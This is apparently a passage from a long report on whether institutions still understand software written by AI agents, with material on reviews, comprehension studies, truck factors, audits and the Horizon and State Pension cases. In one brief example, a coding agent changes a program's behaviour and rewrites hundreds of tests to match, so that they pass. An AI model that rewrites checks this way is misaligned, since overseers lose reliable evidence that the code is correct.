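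He and his colleagues looked for damage and found little. Developers undid merged changes no more often than before, and they didn't submit bug fixes unusually often after AI-authored work. The researchers caution that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. Their study also provides little direct evidence about understanding. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have spent an hour reading it carefully, and a developer may know her own AI-written change very well even if no colleague looks at it. The figures show that other people had fewer chances per change to learn what was entering the system.

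An old bank or government agency might see less of this. In the code repositories the company had created since 2022, developers submitted about 44% more pull requests after they adopted AI. In older repositories the increase was about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no spending limits on AI tools and a public target. But an agency that writes a new system with AI would be working with new code, so its reviewers could face the same increase in pull requests.

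Late in the study, the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so code can enter service there without any colleague reading it. Something similar happens in public repositories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations involved in AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents at once, the rate was below 30%.

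AI doesn't explain all of that difference. The fleet operators' rate was about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, and it fell only to about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. Some of these people evidently already worked without reviewers. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person together with AI closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five agents studied attracted more comments on average than changes from people, though they also merged faster. So reviewers look closely at some AI-written code, and how closely seems to depend on the project.

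Even reviewers may be reading less of the code themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to help them understand pull requests or guide their review. This may well help them, but the study found no sign that it removed the difficulty of keeping up with the volume. A reviewer who reads an AI system's summary of AI-written code may not know whether the summary is right.

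### Nobody reads a compiler's output

An OpenAI developer who goes by "roon" expects many programmers to admit soon that they no longer fully understand the code they submit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"*. He thinks the resulting failures will be harder to debug than usual, but that people will eventually fix them.

There is a good argument for accepting AI-written code that no one has read. Almost nobody reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and COBOL programmers had already accepted this in the 1960s. Institutions also run operating systems, databases and payroll packages that they bought and whose code they have never read. If a bank can trust millions of instructions that no employee has looked at, it seems arbitrary to insist that someone read the code an agent wrote. On this view, programmers will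 come to write in English and treat the code underneath as they now treat machine instructions.

The COBOL line `IF WEEKS-PAID > 26` states a rule completely, and a working compiler turns it into instructions that apply the same rule. A request such as "stop paying claimants who have reached the limit" leaves an AI agent to settle what the limit is, which weeks count towards it, and what happens to a claimant who finds a job and loses it again. Osmani observes that two engineers who work from the same specification will produce programs that behave differently in many small ways, and the same is true of agents. By the time a compiler runs, a person has already made such decisions. When an agent makes them and nobody reads the code, the agency's staff may not know what was decided.

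Osmani points out that a request detailed enough to leave nothing open is more or less the program, written in a language that a computer can't run. People would have to understand the request instead of the code, which may be easier but is still a lot of work.

Compilers are also repeatable. The same compiler with the same settings will normally translate the same program in the same way, so thousands of users test it every day, and a fault that one of them finds can be fixed for all. An agent may write two different programs for the same request. An institution can keep one of them and run it for years, and it will behave as predictably as any other program, but the institution then has to maintain it. A COBOL programmer can throw away the machine instructions and produce them again from the source, whereas a team that throws away AI-written code and asks for it again may get different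 rules about the 26 weeks.

Purchased software seems to have its biggest advantage over AI-written code in who answers for it. A bank that buys a database doesn't understand it, but the supplier employs people who do, and a contract can oblige the supplier to help when it fails. When an agent writes the code, responsibility usually falls on the developer who submitted it, as at Deutsche Bank. If she doesn't understand the program, she can take the blame but can't explain or repair it. Osmani expects "the AI wrote it and we didn't fully review it" to be a poor defence after a failure in a hospital or a bank.

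Purchased software may be getting weaker on this point too. If a supplier's agents write most of its code, the contract still identifies a company that must pay for failures, but fewer people at that company may be able to explain them. Ginac advises institutions to treat generated code like an "untrusted, binary-only, third-party component", meaning a program from a stranger who supplied only the machine instructions. This is much less trust than most institutions give the software they buy.

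The objection shows that people can safely rely on code they have never read when someone else understands it, or when it reliably carries out decisions that people have written down. AI-written code doesn't automatically meet either condition.

### Tests in place of reading

Tests and specifications might make up for the missing understanding. If people write down what a program must do, and a computer checks every version against it, they may not need to read the code. Storey calls such tests "executable intent". They record a purpose, they pass or fail each time someone runs them, and a person can be responsible for them.

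Property-based testing can cover far more cases than a person would think of. A programmer states a rule that must always hold, and a tool generates many inputs to look for exceptions. A benefits agency might require that no claimant ever receive more than 26 weekly payments in a year. The tool could generate thousands of work histories and run them through the whole system. If the programs updated the count in the wrong order and paid a 27th week, the tool would have a good chance of catching the error, even if nobody had read the code. Passing doesn't prove that the rule always holds. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, is stronger but costs more.

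A property of this kind could also have helped Ginac's engineer. The tests in his story all passed, but apparently none required that a purchase, with all its retries, lead to at most one charge. Someone who had written that requirement and tested the full retry process could have found the fault before any customer did, even without knowing where the service created its keys.

Tests cover only the requirements that somebody has thought of. Osmani gives the example of a program in which items turn completely transparent when a user drags them. Nobody writes a test for that because nobody expects it. He also describes an agent that changes how a program behaves and then updates hundreds of tests to match. The tests all pass, but a person has to work out whether the old tests or the new behaviour is wrong. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests may record only what the code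 happens to do.

Tests therefore substitute best for reading the code when the rule exists outside the program. For example, a statute sets the number of weeks of benefits, so a lawyer who can't program could check whether the test uses the right number. Tests work badly when the rule is recorded only in the code, because there is nothing to check it against. Much old COBOL is in this position because the documents have been lost. AI-written code can be in it from the start, if the AI agent settled a question that nobody at the agency had thought to ask.

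## How to measure whether anyone understands a system

An agency that relies on tests instead of reading its code may still want to know how much of the system its staff understand, because someone will eventually have to repair it. Finding out requires asking people questions about the program and checking their answers, since the code can't show what they understand. Researchers have done this with individual programmers working with and without AI, usually on small programs and for no more than a few hours. The usual shortcut for whole institutions is to look up who wrote each file, which works badly when an AI agent wrote them.

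### Planted errors in small programs

One way to test whether a programmer understands her code is to break it and see how quickly she finds the fault. Julian Oertel and two colleagues did this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. They gave three small Java problems to each of 38 people, including students, academic staff and professional developers. The results cover the 35 who finished. Each participant solved one problem without AI, solved another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. Everyone worked under every condition (a crossover design), so the results don't depend on which group got the better programmers.

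The researchers then planted errors, such as a minus sign in place of a plus or a limit off by one. They put four into each program the participants had produced, and five into a ready-made solution to the third problem. The participants had not known this test was coming, so they had no special reason to study their code while they produced it.

| | Own code, without AI | Own code, with AI | Unseen code |
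|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Seconds per error found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Average time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | none |

The seconds per error are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between the problems and the participants. The raw averages were higher (37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds) but in the same order.

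Participants who used AI saved about ten minutes of writing and spent only about half a minute longer searching for errors afterwards. But they missed one error in five, compared with about one in nine in the code they had written themselves.

The difference between code people had written themselves and code they had produced with AI was only just statistically significant, but the difference between both kinds and unseen code was large. Someone who asks an AI for code, tries it and repairs it seems to know less about it than if she had written it, but much more than a stranger would. If this held for large systems, an institution would lose more understanding when a developer resigned than when she started to use AI.

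Memory explained some of the difference. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the errors they found in programs they wrote themselves, and for 34.3% of those they found in AI-assisted programs. They took the test in the same session they produced the code, so the experiment doesn't show how much of either program they would remember a year later, when a maintainer might need that knowledge.

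The programs were also tiny. Each problem required one method, a named block of code that does one job, such as calculating an invoice. The AI was a fairly small model that ran on the researchers' own equipment, and on one of the three problems it had failed all ten trial attempts when given only the description. Participants therefore had to read and fix some of its code, and probably learned from doing so. A stronger model might leave them less to do, but the researchers point out that its code might also be closer to what people expect, and so easier to follow.

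They tested a chatbot rather than a coding agent, which does far more of the work itself. Their paper describes a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with either a chatbot or an agent. The students who used an agent scored substantially lower on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for. This is the more worrying result for an institution that hands whole features to agents, because the purpose of old code is what maintainers most often don't know and have the most trouble recovering.

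### Learning a new tool, and eight weeks of student diaries

Ginac's evidence for non-construction, where nobody ever forms an understanding of the code, comes from an experiment with 52 developers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had them learn Trio, a library (a ready-made collection of code) for running several tasks at once. More than half had at least seven years of programming experience, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

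The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The groups differed most on questions about finding and explaining faults. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them how Trio fails.

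Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are far too small for precise comparisons, and the developers chose how to work, so the two may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

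Thousands of programs can use Trio, so knowing it is more like knowing COBOL than knowing the IRS's Master File. An institution can hire someone who knows Trio. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people learn less when AI does their work, but only indirect evidence about whether they understand a particular system. It would matter more to institutions if programmers learned less in every job, because fewer could then take over a difficult system.

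In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) analysed 621 diaries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden, who spent eight weeks building apps in teams of four to six. Some students pasted in code they didn't understand and had trouble only later in the project, when they needed to change it. Some gradually stopped reading documentation or working through errors themselves. Others missed the AI's mistakes because they lacked the knowledge to recognise them. Ahmad sees this as a trap, because people often turn to AI precisely because they lack that knowledge. But other students used AI to explain code, or rewrote what it gave them before adding it to the project.

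One student observed that AI-written code was hard to fit into the project without understanding it. That difficulty forced people to learn a little about the code. A coding agent that edits the project's files directly removes the difficulty and probably some of the learning.

The diaries cover a more realistic stretch of time than a one-hour experiment, and they show how a gap in understanding can open between one stage of a project and the next. They don't show how large or common the gap was, because Ahmad had no comparison group that worked without AI and didn't test what the students understood.

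### Trials that found no clear harm

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, used a larger program than the other experiments. They asked 21 students to add user registration to a shopping website with 247 files, which meant changing at least five of them. Eleven students could use ChatGPT, and ten could use only ordinary web pages. Each student then drew a diagram of the relevant parts of the system and answered questions about the details. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.59 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without.

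That is almost no difference, but individual scores varied so much that a study this size could easily have missed a real gap of 0.2 in either direction.

The researchers also sorted the students into types. The eight they called "AI-steered" averaged 0.36, about half the score of the others. The low score is partly a result of the sorting, because the researchers looked at the comprehension results, including the diagrams, when they assigned the types. Three of the eight also had no access to AI during the task. The gap therefore doesn't show that heavy use of AI stopped these students from understanding the website. People may also rely on AI because they find a system hard to understand.

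The study does show convincingly that finished work can be a poor sign of understanding. Four of the five AI-steered students who had ChatGPT completed the first task, but none of them could complete a similar second task without help.

*Echoes of AI* (2025), a trial by Borg and colleagues, is closer to what happens to programs in use, because other developers later had to change the code by hand. The original developers' use of AI neither clearly helped nor clearly hindered the later ones. This is reassuring for anyone who inherits AI-written code, since a stranger can apparently work on it about as well as on code that a person wrote.

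But a trial of this kind can't detect the loss that matters most in an institution, because the second group of developers were strangers to the program in either case. In an office, a newcomer would often ask whoever wrote the program, and an author who had never understood her own AI-written code would have little to tell him. Borg and colleagues say they still worry about cognitive debt, and note that AI assistants had already become far more capable than the ones they had studied half a year earlier.

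Studies of learning in other subjects are just as mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had studied with AI did better on a test, and the gain was still there a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's immediate work but made their later unaided work worse, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, Mahmoud (2026) discusses an analysis by Boolzen and colleagues that pooled studies from science and technical subjects. They found that AI improved learning on average, but the effect disappeared when they corrected for the tendency of positive results to get published.

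An average like this may not mean much, because "using AI" covers very different activities. People often seem to learn when they ask for explanations, but often don't when they ask for finished work. In most of these studies the participants chose which to do, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the choice and how much from the kind of person who makes it. Even so, an institution would learn little about what its staff understand from whether they use AI, or even how often.

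### Who knows which part

Even if every programmer in an institution took such a test, their average score would not show how well the institution understands its system. Suppose ten programmers each understand a tenth of the code, so their average score is 10%. If they know different tenths, together they understand all of it, though the institution loses a tenth whenever one of them leaves. If they all know the same tenth, nobody understands the other 90%.

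The institution therefore has to find out who knows which part. Testing everyone on everything would take far too long, so researchers estimate it from version control, the record that programmers keep of who changed each file and when. They give each developer a degree-of-authorship score for each file. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A novel approach for estimating truck factors*, used this formula:

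**score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)**

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if she didn't. DL is the number of changes she has made to it, and AC is the number other people have made. Because of the natural logarithm, ln, the first few changes by other people lower her score much more than later ones do. The numbers in the formula come from earlier research in which programmers rated how well they knew pieces of code.

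Suppose Ana created the file that calculates benefit payments and has changed it 10 times since, while Ben has changed it 5 times. Ana's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 10 − 0.321 × ln(6), or about 5.46. Ben's is 3.293 + 0 + 0.164 × 5 − 0.321 × ln(11), or about 3.34.

A developer counts as an author of the file if her score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score anyone has for that file. Ben meets the first condition, but his score is 61% of Ana's, so Ana is the file's only author.

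The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of a system without anyone who knows it. To estimate it, Avelino and his colleagues identify each file's authors, then remove the developer who authored the most files. They repeat the removal until more than half of the files have no author left. If Ana is the only author of 35 files out of 100 and Ben is the only author of another 20, removing Ana leaves 35 files without an author and removing Ben brings the total to 55, so the truck factor is 2.

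A project's truck factor takes little work to calculate, and the results can be alarming. Wheeler (2026) notes in *The Substrate Collapse* that about two-thirds of the 133 popular software projects Avelino and his colleagues examined had a truck factor of two or less.

The score is a rough guide. It has no term for time, so a developer who wrote a file in 2006 and hasn't opened it since still counts as its author if nobody else has touched it. The rarely used parts of an old tax system would therefore look better understood than they are. The score can also miss knowledge, because a developer who spent five years learning the Master File may understand programs she has never changed. If an agency copied its COBOL into a modern version-control system in 2015, the record may name whoever did the copying as the creator of every file.

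### Authors who never read their code

Wheeler, an independent researcher, argues that AI has made all measures of this kind invalid. They all assume that whoever wrote a piece of code understood it, at least for a while. That was usually true when people had to write nearly all code themselves, because it is hard to write a complicated program without forming some idea of how it works. But when an agent writes a file and a person merges it, the record may list the person as its author whether she studied the code, skimmed it or never opened it.

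In the benefits example, Ana might have asked an agent to create the file and make all 10 changes, then merged everything without reading it. If the changes carry her name, she still scores 5.46. A manager who looked at the figures would think the agency had an expert on benefit payments.

Wheeler argues that the scores can't be fixed by subtracting the lines an agent wrote, giving less credit for changes approved within seconds, or making any other adjustment, because the record doesn't show who understands the code. Someone may have merged a file without understanding any of it, while a colleague who never edited it may have read it closely and understood it well.

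This goes too far. The record can't settle whether a particular person understands a particular file, but a measure can be useful without being right every time. In Oertel's experiment, people found 80% of the planted errors in programs they had produced with AI and 66.9% in programs they had never seen, so authorship was still some evidence of understanding. It is weaker evidence than it used to be, and probably weaker still when an agent does nearly all the work. Records of how long people spent on a review might make the scores a little more reliable again.

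Wheeler is more convincing about comparisons. Developers at one company may study everything they merge while those at another study almost nothing, yet both companies could have a truck factor of six. Before AI, a manager had some reason to think that two companies with the same truck factor were about equally safe.

Wheeler also expects that, in systems with a lot of AI-written code, the truck factor will not predict how well teams deal with unfamiliar failures, but a direct measure of their understanding will. The paper's argument fails if the truck factor still predicts this as well as it did before AI. Nobody can run this test yet. Wheeler gives no figure for how well the truck factor predicted such outcomes in the past, and concedes that nobody has built a direct measure of understanding for a whole system and its team.

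### Figures that stay normal

Ginac explains why a serious loss of understanding may not affect the other numbers managers already watch. Test results, delivery speed and defect counts describe the code, while headcount and length of service describe the staff. Understanding is a relation between the staff and the code, so it can change while both sets of figures stay the same.

In his story about duplicate charges, the engineer has the same job, seniority and authority to approve changes as she had three years earlier, but the code has changed beyond what she knows. A newcomer who lets AI do the work from the start will usually work faster, so performance measures may even improve. Managers of old systems have had the same difficulty. The Master File met all its performance targets while the IRS was losing developers.

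A high acceptance rate for AI-written work is as ambiguous as approval without comment. Ginac cites Amazon's 2024 claim that its developers had shipped 79% of the code reviews generated by an AI agent without further changes, but that figure doesn't show how closely the developers had checked them.

Investigations after a failure could provide better evidence, but they seldom examine whether anyone understood the system. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site was unavailable for about six hours, and press reports linked this and other recent incidents to AI. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that one case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The dispute was about what AI had done, and Ginac points out that the public record doesn't show whether the engineers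 understood the system that failed.

Asking people how well they understand their code may work better than it sounds. In Oertel's experiment, participants who rated their understanding higher tended to find errors faster. But 18 of the 33 people who rated both of their programs gave them the same rating, although the group as a whole did worse on the AI-assisted ones. People can also be badly wrong about related matters. Wheeler cites a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 19% slower. (METR now thinks that newer tools probably do save time.) Employees also have a reason to exaggerate their understanding if they think their jobs depend on the answer.

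### Testing people on the system they run

Having people demonstrate what they know would be better. Mahmoud suggests that students explain, check, modify and take responsibility for AI-assisted work, and that teachers ask them some time later to change it. The delay tests what they have retained. Wheeler lists similar tasks for professionals, such as predicting what a program will do with an unfamiliar input, finding the right place for a change and reconstructing the reason for a design decision.

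These tasks test different kinds of knowledge, so a single score would hide which kinds someone lacks. A maintainer might correctly predict that the program will refuse a 27th week of benefits without knowing whether the limit comes from a statute. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) makes a related distinction, scoring developers separately on their understanding of the solution and of the process that led to it. Scalabrino, Oliveto and colleagues have designed an experiment on whether developers who use AI can still argue for their choices, which comes closer to testing whether they know the reasons.

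Ginac defines the debt as the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain. An agency could estimate this by picking, say, 100 rules at random from its benefits system and asking the maintainers responsible to explain, without AI, what the program does in each case and why. If the maintainers can't explain 40 of them, the best estimate is that they can't explain 40% of all the rules in the system, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

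This method would have plenty of problems. Someone would have to decide what counts as one rule, which isn't obvious in a program of several million lines. A random sample would also give a rule about the layout of a letter the same weight as one that cuts off a family's income. Someone would have to know the right answers or work them out by running the program, and there may be no record of the reasons behind old rules to check answers against. The result would still be more informative than a truck factor, because it would at least measure whether people understand the system.

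Cheating is a more practical difficulty. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did. Participants complied reliably only after the researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. An employer that wanted honest results would probably have to watch its staff take the test, and the staff would dislike being watched.

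### Time to diagnosis

Ginac has proposed a way to find out whether a low score on such a test has practical consequences. He predicts that teams that rely heavily on AI will take longer than other teams to find the cause of an unfamiliar failure, even if they notice it just as quickly and have no more defects.

Suppose that at 9:00 a payment service starts charging customers twice. An automatic alarm goes off at 9:05, and the engineers find the cause at 13:05. The time to detection is five minutes, which depends mostly on the alarm. The time to diagnosis is four hours, which should grow if nobody understands the code.

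His study would go roughly as follows:

1. Measure how much of each maintainer's merged code AI generated, in each part of the system.
2. Test the maintainers without AI. They explain how a part behaves, predict the effect of a change and find a planted fault.
3. When a real failure occurs, use the earlier test to decide whether anyone who responded to it had understood the code that failed.
4. Compare the time to diagnosis in organisations that use a lot of AI with the time in similar organisations that use less.

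The test has to come before the failure, because people learn about the code while they repair it. The organisations also have to be similar in other respects that affect diagnosis, including the complexity of their systems, the quality of their monitoring, staff turnover, experience of earlier incidents and how serious the failures were. Otherwise a slow diagnosis might only show that experienced people had resigned, a problem that already occurs in COBOL systems without AI.

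Ginac lists three results that would refute his prediction. Maintainers in organisations that rely heavily on AI might understand their systems as well as maintainers elsewhere do. They might understand them less well but diagnose unfamiliar failures just as fast. Or they might take longer, but only because of differences in other factors, such as complexity and turnover.

He presented this design as a sketch and said nobody had yet carried out the study. The closest data Wheeler cites come from the software-measurement company Faros AI, which reported in 2026 that incidents per merged change had tripled. This doesn't test Ginac's prediction, because the increase could come from worse code or from the growing share of changes that nobody reviewed, and the figure doesn't measure how long it took anyone to find the cause.

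The study would be hard to carry out well. Unfamiliar failures are rare, so researchers would need many organisations or many years. Few companies would let outsiders test their engineers and then read the records of their worst failures. Organisations that use a lot of AI may also be younger, with newer systems, and matching cannot remove every such difference. AI may also make systems larger and more complex. An organisation would want to know about the delays this causes, but Ginac deliberately excludes them from his comparison to isolate the effect of lost understanding.

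An AI agent could also find the fault in ten minutes, and the time to diagnosis would look excellent even though nobody on the staff could explain the system. Under Ginac's rules, this would count against his prediction, which seems fair because what he predicted would not have happened. But the organisation could diagnose failures only while the agent was available and right.

An agency with an old COBOL system could try a smaller version of this study on its own staff. It could record which parts of the system someone there can explain, wait for failures, and compare how long staff take to diagnose failures in those parts with how long they take in the parts nobody can explain. The staff would be the same and the monitoring similar, so the agency would have fewer differences to control for, but it would still have to allow for the possibility that the parts nobody can explain are also the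 most complicated. The study might take a long time, because some of those parts run only once in ten years.

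## What happens to audit when no one can explain the code

Auditors have to tell a legislature, court or bank supervisor whether a system follows the rules, often within a few months. They are outsiders who rarely know the code well, so they usually ask its maintainers to explain it. If the maintainers can't, auditors can still check a good deal, but some kinds of error become very hard to find.

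### What an auditor needs

An auditor checking software that stops paying benefit claimants after 26 weeks needs a statement of what the software should do, links between that statement and the code, a record of changes, and someone who can answer her questions. Old systems often lack several of these.

Without a statement of what the program should do, an auditor can describe its behaviour but can't judge it. She might notice a payment of minus $40, or two claimants in identical circumstances who receive different amounts, but she can't tell whether a 26-week limit is correct. She can check some rules against the statute, but statutes leave many details open, such as whether a week with two days of work counts towards the limit. The agency may have settled that in a memo that nobody kept.

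Programmers call the links between requirements and code traceability. An auditor can follow these links from the law to the code to find rules the program leaves out, or from the code back to the law to find rules nobody authorised. Without the links, she can still test the program against each rule in the law, but she will probably miss the unauthorised ones. For example, a programmer might have added a line in 1991 that holds back payments to anyone who moves house twice in a month, because of a fraud at the time. Nothing in the statute would give the auditor a reason to test that case.

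The record of changes matters most when someone disputes an old decision. A claimant who lost her benefits last March needs to know what the program did then, but without old versions of the code, the auditor can test only the current program.

No set of documents covers every question, so the auditor also needs someone who knows the system. If no one does, she has to experiment on the program, which is slow and won't show why it was written that way. If only one person does, she has to rely on the word of someone whose work she is supposed to be checking.

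### Auditing by outputs alone

If all four are missing, an auditor can still compare the program's payments with what the law requires. This is a legitimate method, because a claimant needs the right payment whether or not anyone understands the code. By recalculating a thousand payments by hand, the auditor may learn more about them than by spending the same time reading COBOL.

An auditor can't test every case. If a payment depends on 40 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the claimant has children or has worked in another state, there are 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. At 1,000 tests a second, running them all would take about 35 years, and one more condition would double that.

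Most of those combinations never occur, so she would normally check a random sample of real payments. If she checks 1,000 and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all payments are wrong. In a system that pays 12.4 million people, that still means up to about 37,000 people could be paid incorrectly. Those people may also share a rare circumstance, such as an unusual kind of widowhood, that a sample of 1,000 would probably miss.

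Testing is even less adequate when failures have to be extremely rare. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners, including an architect of driver-assistance software for cars who aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. To show that rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, the company would need to drive about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years for a single car.

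Understanding the code can make testing much easier. If the auditor knows that the 40 conditions fall into four groups of ten that don't affect each other, she can test each group separately. That takes 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tests, or about four seconds. But someone has to read the code to establish that the groups are separate. If two of them share a flag that nobody noticed, all 4,096 tests may pass while the program still gives wrong results.

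Output testing also requires someone who knows the right answer. An auditor can look it up if the law is clear, but in complicated cases she may need a specialist, and the specialists may have retired along with the programmers. She can instead use the old system as the standard, as the IRS did with the Individual Master File, but if the old program has underpaid widows since 1985, a new one that matches it will underpay them too.

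### Pensions underpaid since 1985

Some errors in Britain's State Pension payments went unnoticed for decades, though they only partly involved computers. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions had underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners. The Department expected to owe £1,053 million to those it could trace, or about £8,900 each. The earliest underpayment it had found dated from 1985, and the largest was £128,448.37.

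Most of those affected were women. Some should have received more when their husbands reached pension age or died, and others when they turned 80. The computer didn't make these increases automatically in such cases, so a caseworker had to set a prompt, sometimes years in advance, and another had to act on it when it came up. Some caseworkers forgot to set the prompt. The department also gave new claims priority over prompts on old ones, and staff made mistakes on the prompts they did handle.

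The National Audit Office blamed repeated human error, some of which it thought almost inevitable because so much of the work was manual and the rules were so complicated. The only problems it attributed to the computer systems were that they automated little of the work and that caseworkers had to look up information in at least three of them. It didn't report a fault in any program or mention COBOL.

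The case is still relevant because it shows why the department's own checks missed the errors. From 2009, its quality checks looked mainly at whether staff had correctly handled recent events, such as a change of address, and not at whether the whole pension was right. The department also sampled payments to measure fraud and error, but the amount wrongly withheld in any one year was too small for the sampling to reveal a serious problem.

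The department had underpaid about 0.9% of people receiving the older basic pension, so a random sample of 1,000 would have contained about nine of them. Someone who recalculated every pension in that sample from scratch would probably have found several, but only by knowing the rules, which the National Audit Office says only a small group of specialists fully understood. The department also didn't investigate whether the individual errors it found had a common cause.

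Pensioners and outsiders eventually noticed the underpayments. From January 2020 the former pensions minister Steve Webb and the journalist Tanya Jefferies sent the department examples, and that August it scanned its whole system for people who might be affected. It could presumably have run a similar scan years earlier if anyone had known what to look for. Even while correcting the underpayments, staff made new errors for the same reasons as before.

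An automated system might have avoided the forgotten prompts. But if a programmer had misunderstood the rule for widows, the program would have applied the mistake to every widow, and the checks that missed the caseworkers' errors could have missed it too.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In the British Post Office scandal, courts relied on a program that the defendants couldn't examine. The program, Horizon, was the accounting system in Post Office branches, which sub-postmasters run as small businesses. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster of taking the money. Hundreds were wrongly convicted on false evidence produced by faults in Horizon, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

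Unlike the COBOL cases, Horizon was a new system when the prosecutions began, and its supplier, Fujitsu, still had staff who knew and maintained it. But the sub-postmasters on trial had no access to the program.

The law made their position worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in court to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

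A sub-postmaster could rarely produce that evidence. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that defendants could only point to the shortfalls, while the Post Office and Fujitsu had access to the system and no matching duty to disclose its possible faults. June Tooby, who ran a branch with an earlier accounting program called Capture, told the judge in her own case that the computer was wrong and explained why. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has read the transcript, says the judge dismissed the idea out of hand.

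Each successful prosecution appeared to reinforce Horizon's reputation for reliability, according to a judgment quoted in Infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal*. Treating the convictions as evidence that the system worked is like auditing a program by checking its answers against a list copied from the program.

It is not clear how much of the harm came from the presumption itself. Many commentators blame the Post Office's failure to disclose documents, which Infolaw calls "partly true". Lawyers defending Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress who went to prison while pregnant, had asked several times for more information about Horizon. If the rule on computer evidence had been different but the Post Office had been just as secretive, it might have had an employee testify that the system worked. But it would have had to present that claim as evidence, and the defence could have questioned the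 employee about it.

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti and three other members of the House of Lords proposed restoring section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption can create "an enormous obstacle for defendants". Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* sets out her objection that the amendment covered too much. Text messages, medical records and vehicle-licensing printouts all come from computers, and she argued that courts might come to a standstill if prosecutors had to prove that each machine was working. She saw a stronger case for a rule limited to convictions that rest mainly or entirely on computer evidence. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

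The Lords returned to the subject on 10 March and discussed making the change through court procedure rules instead. Parallel Parliament's record of the debate includes a complaint that this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge an error without proper access to the system that produced it. The government had asked for evidence on the presumption of reliability in January 2025, but it was still the law more than a year later.

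Levitt's objection is a good one, but it doesn't justify the present rule for accounting software. A text message is easy to compare with the copy on the other person's phone, but a shortfall that exists only as the result of a long calculation has no independent copy, so an explanation of the program matters there.

If nobody could explain the program, restoring section 69 might help less than its supporters hope. A prosecutor would have to show that a system written by AI was working properly, and might have only test results and a history of few complaints. The court could exclude the evidence, or it could accept a routine certificate that nobody can question. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has suggested asking for evidence of regular review and of the technical standards the system meets. An institution could supply this evidence even if nobody on its staff could explain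 every line, but a defendant would still need an expert to judge whether the review was any good.

Capture shows how quickly evidence about a program can disappear. When Lord Beamish first raised its faults, the Post Office had no information about the software, which had run from floppy disks. Campaigners had to piece together how it worked, with help from people who came forward. Fewer than 30 Capture cases have gone to the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice. The first was on its way to the Court of Appeal in March 2026, and the Post Office was opposing it.

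### Auditing AI-written code

AI-written code makes some parts of an audit easier and others harder. The most obvious problem is volume. At the company He et al. studied, the number of changes that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold in just over a year, so an auditor there could rely much less on the staff's own checks. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports a survey of American technology companies in which most teams said they often deploy AI-written code without checking it line by line.

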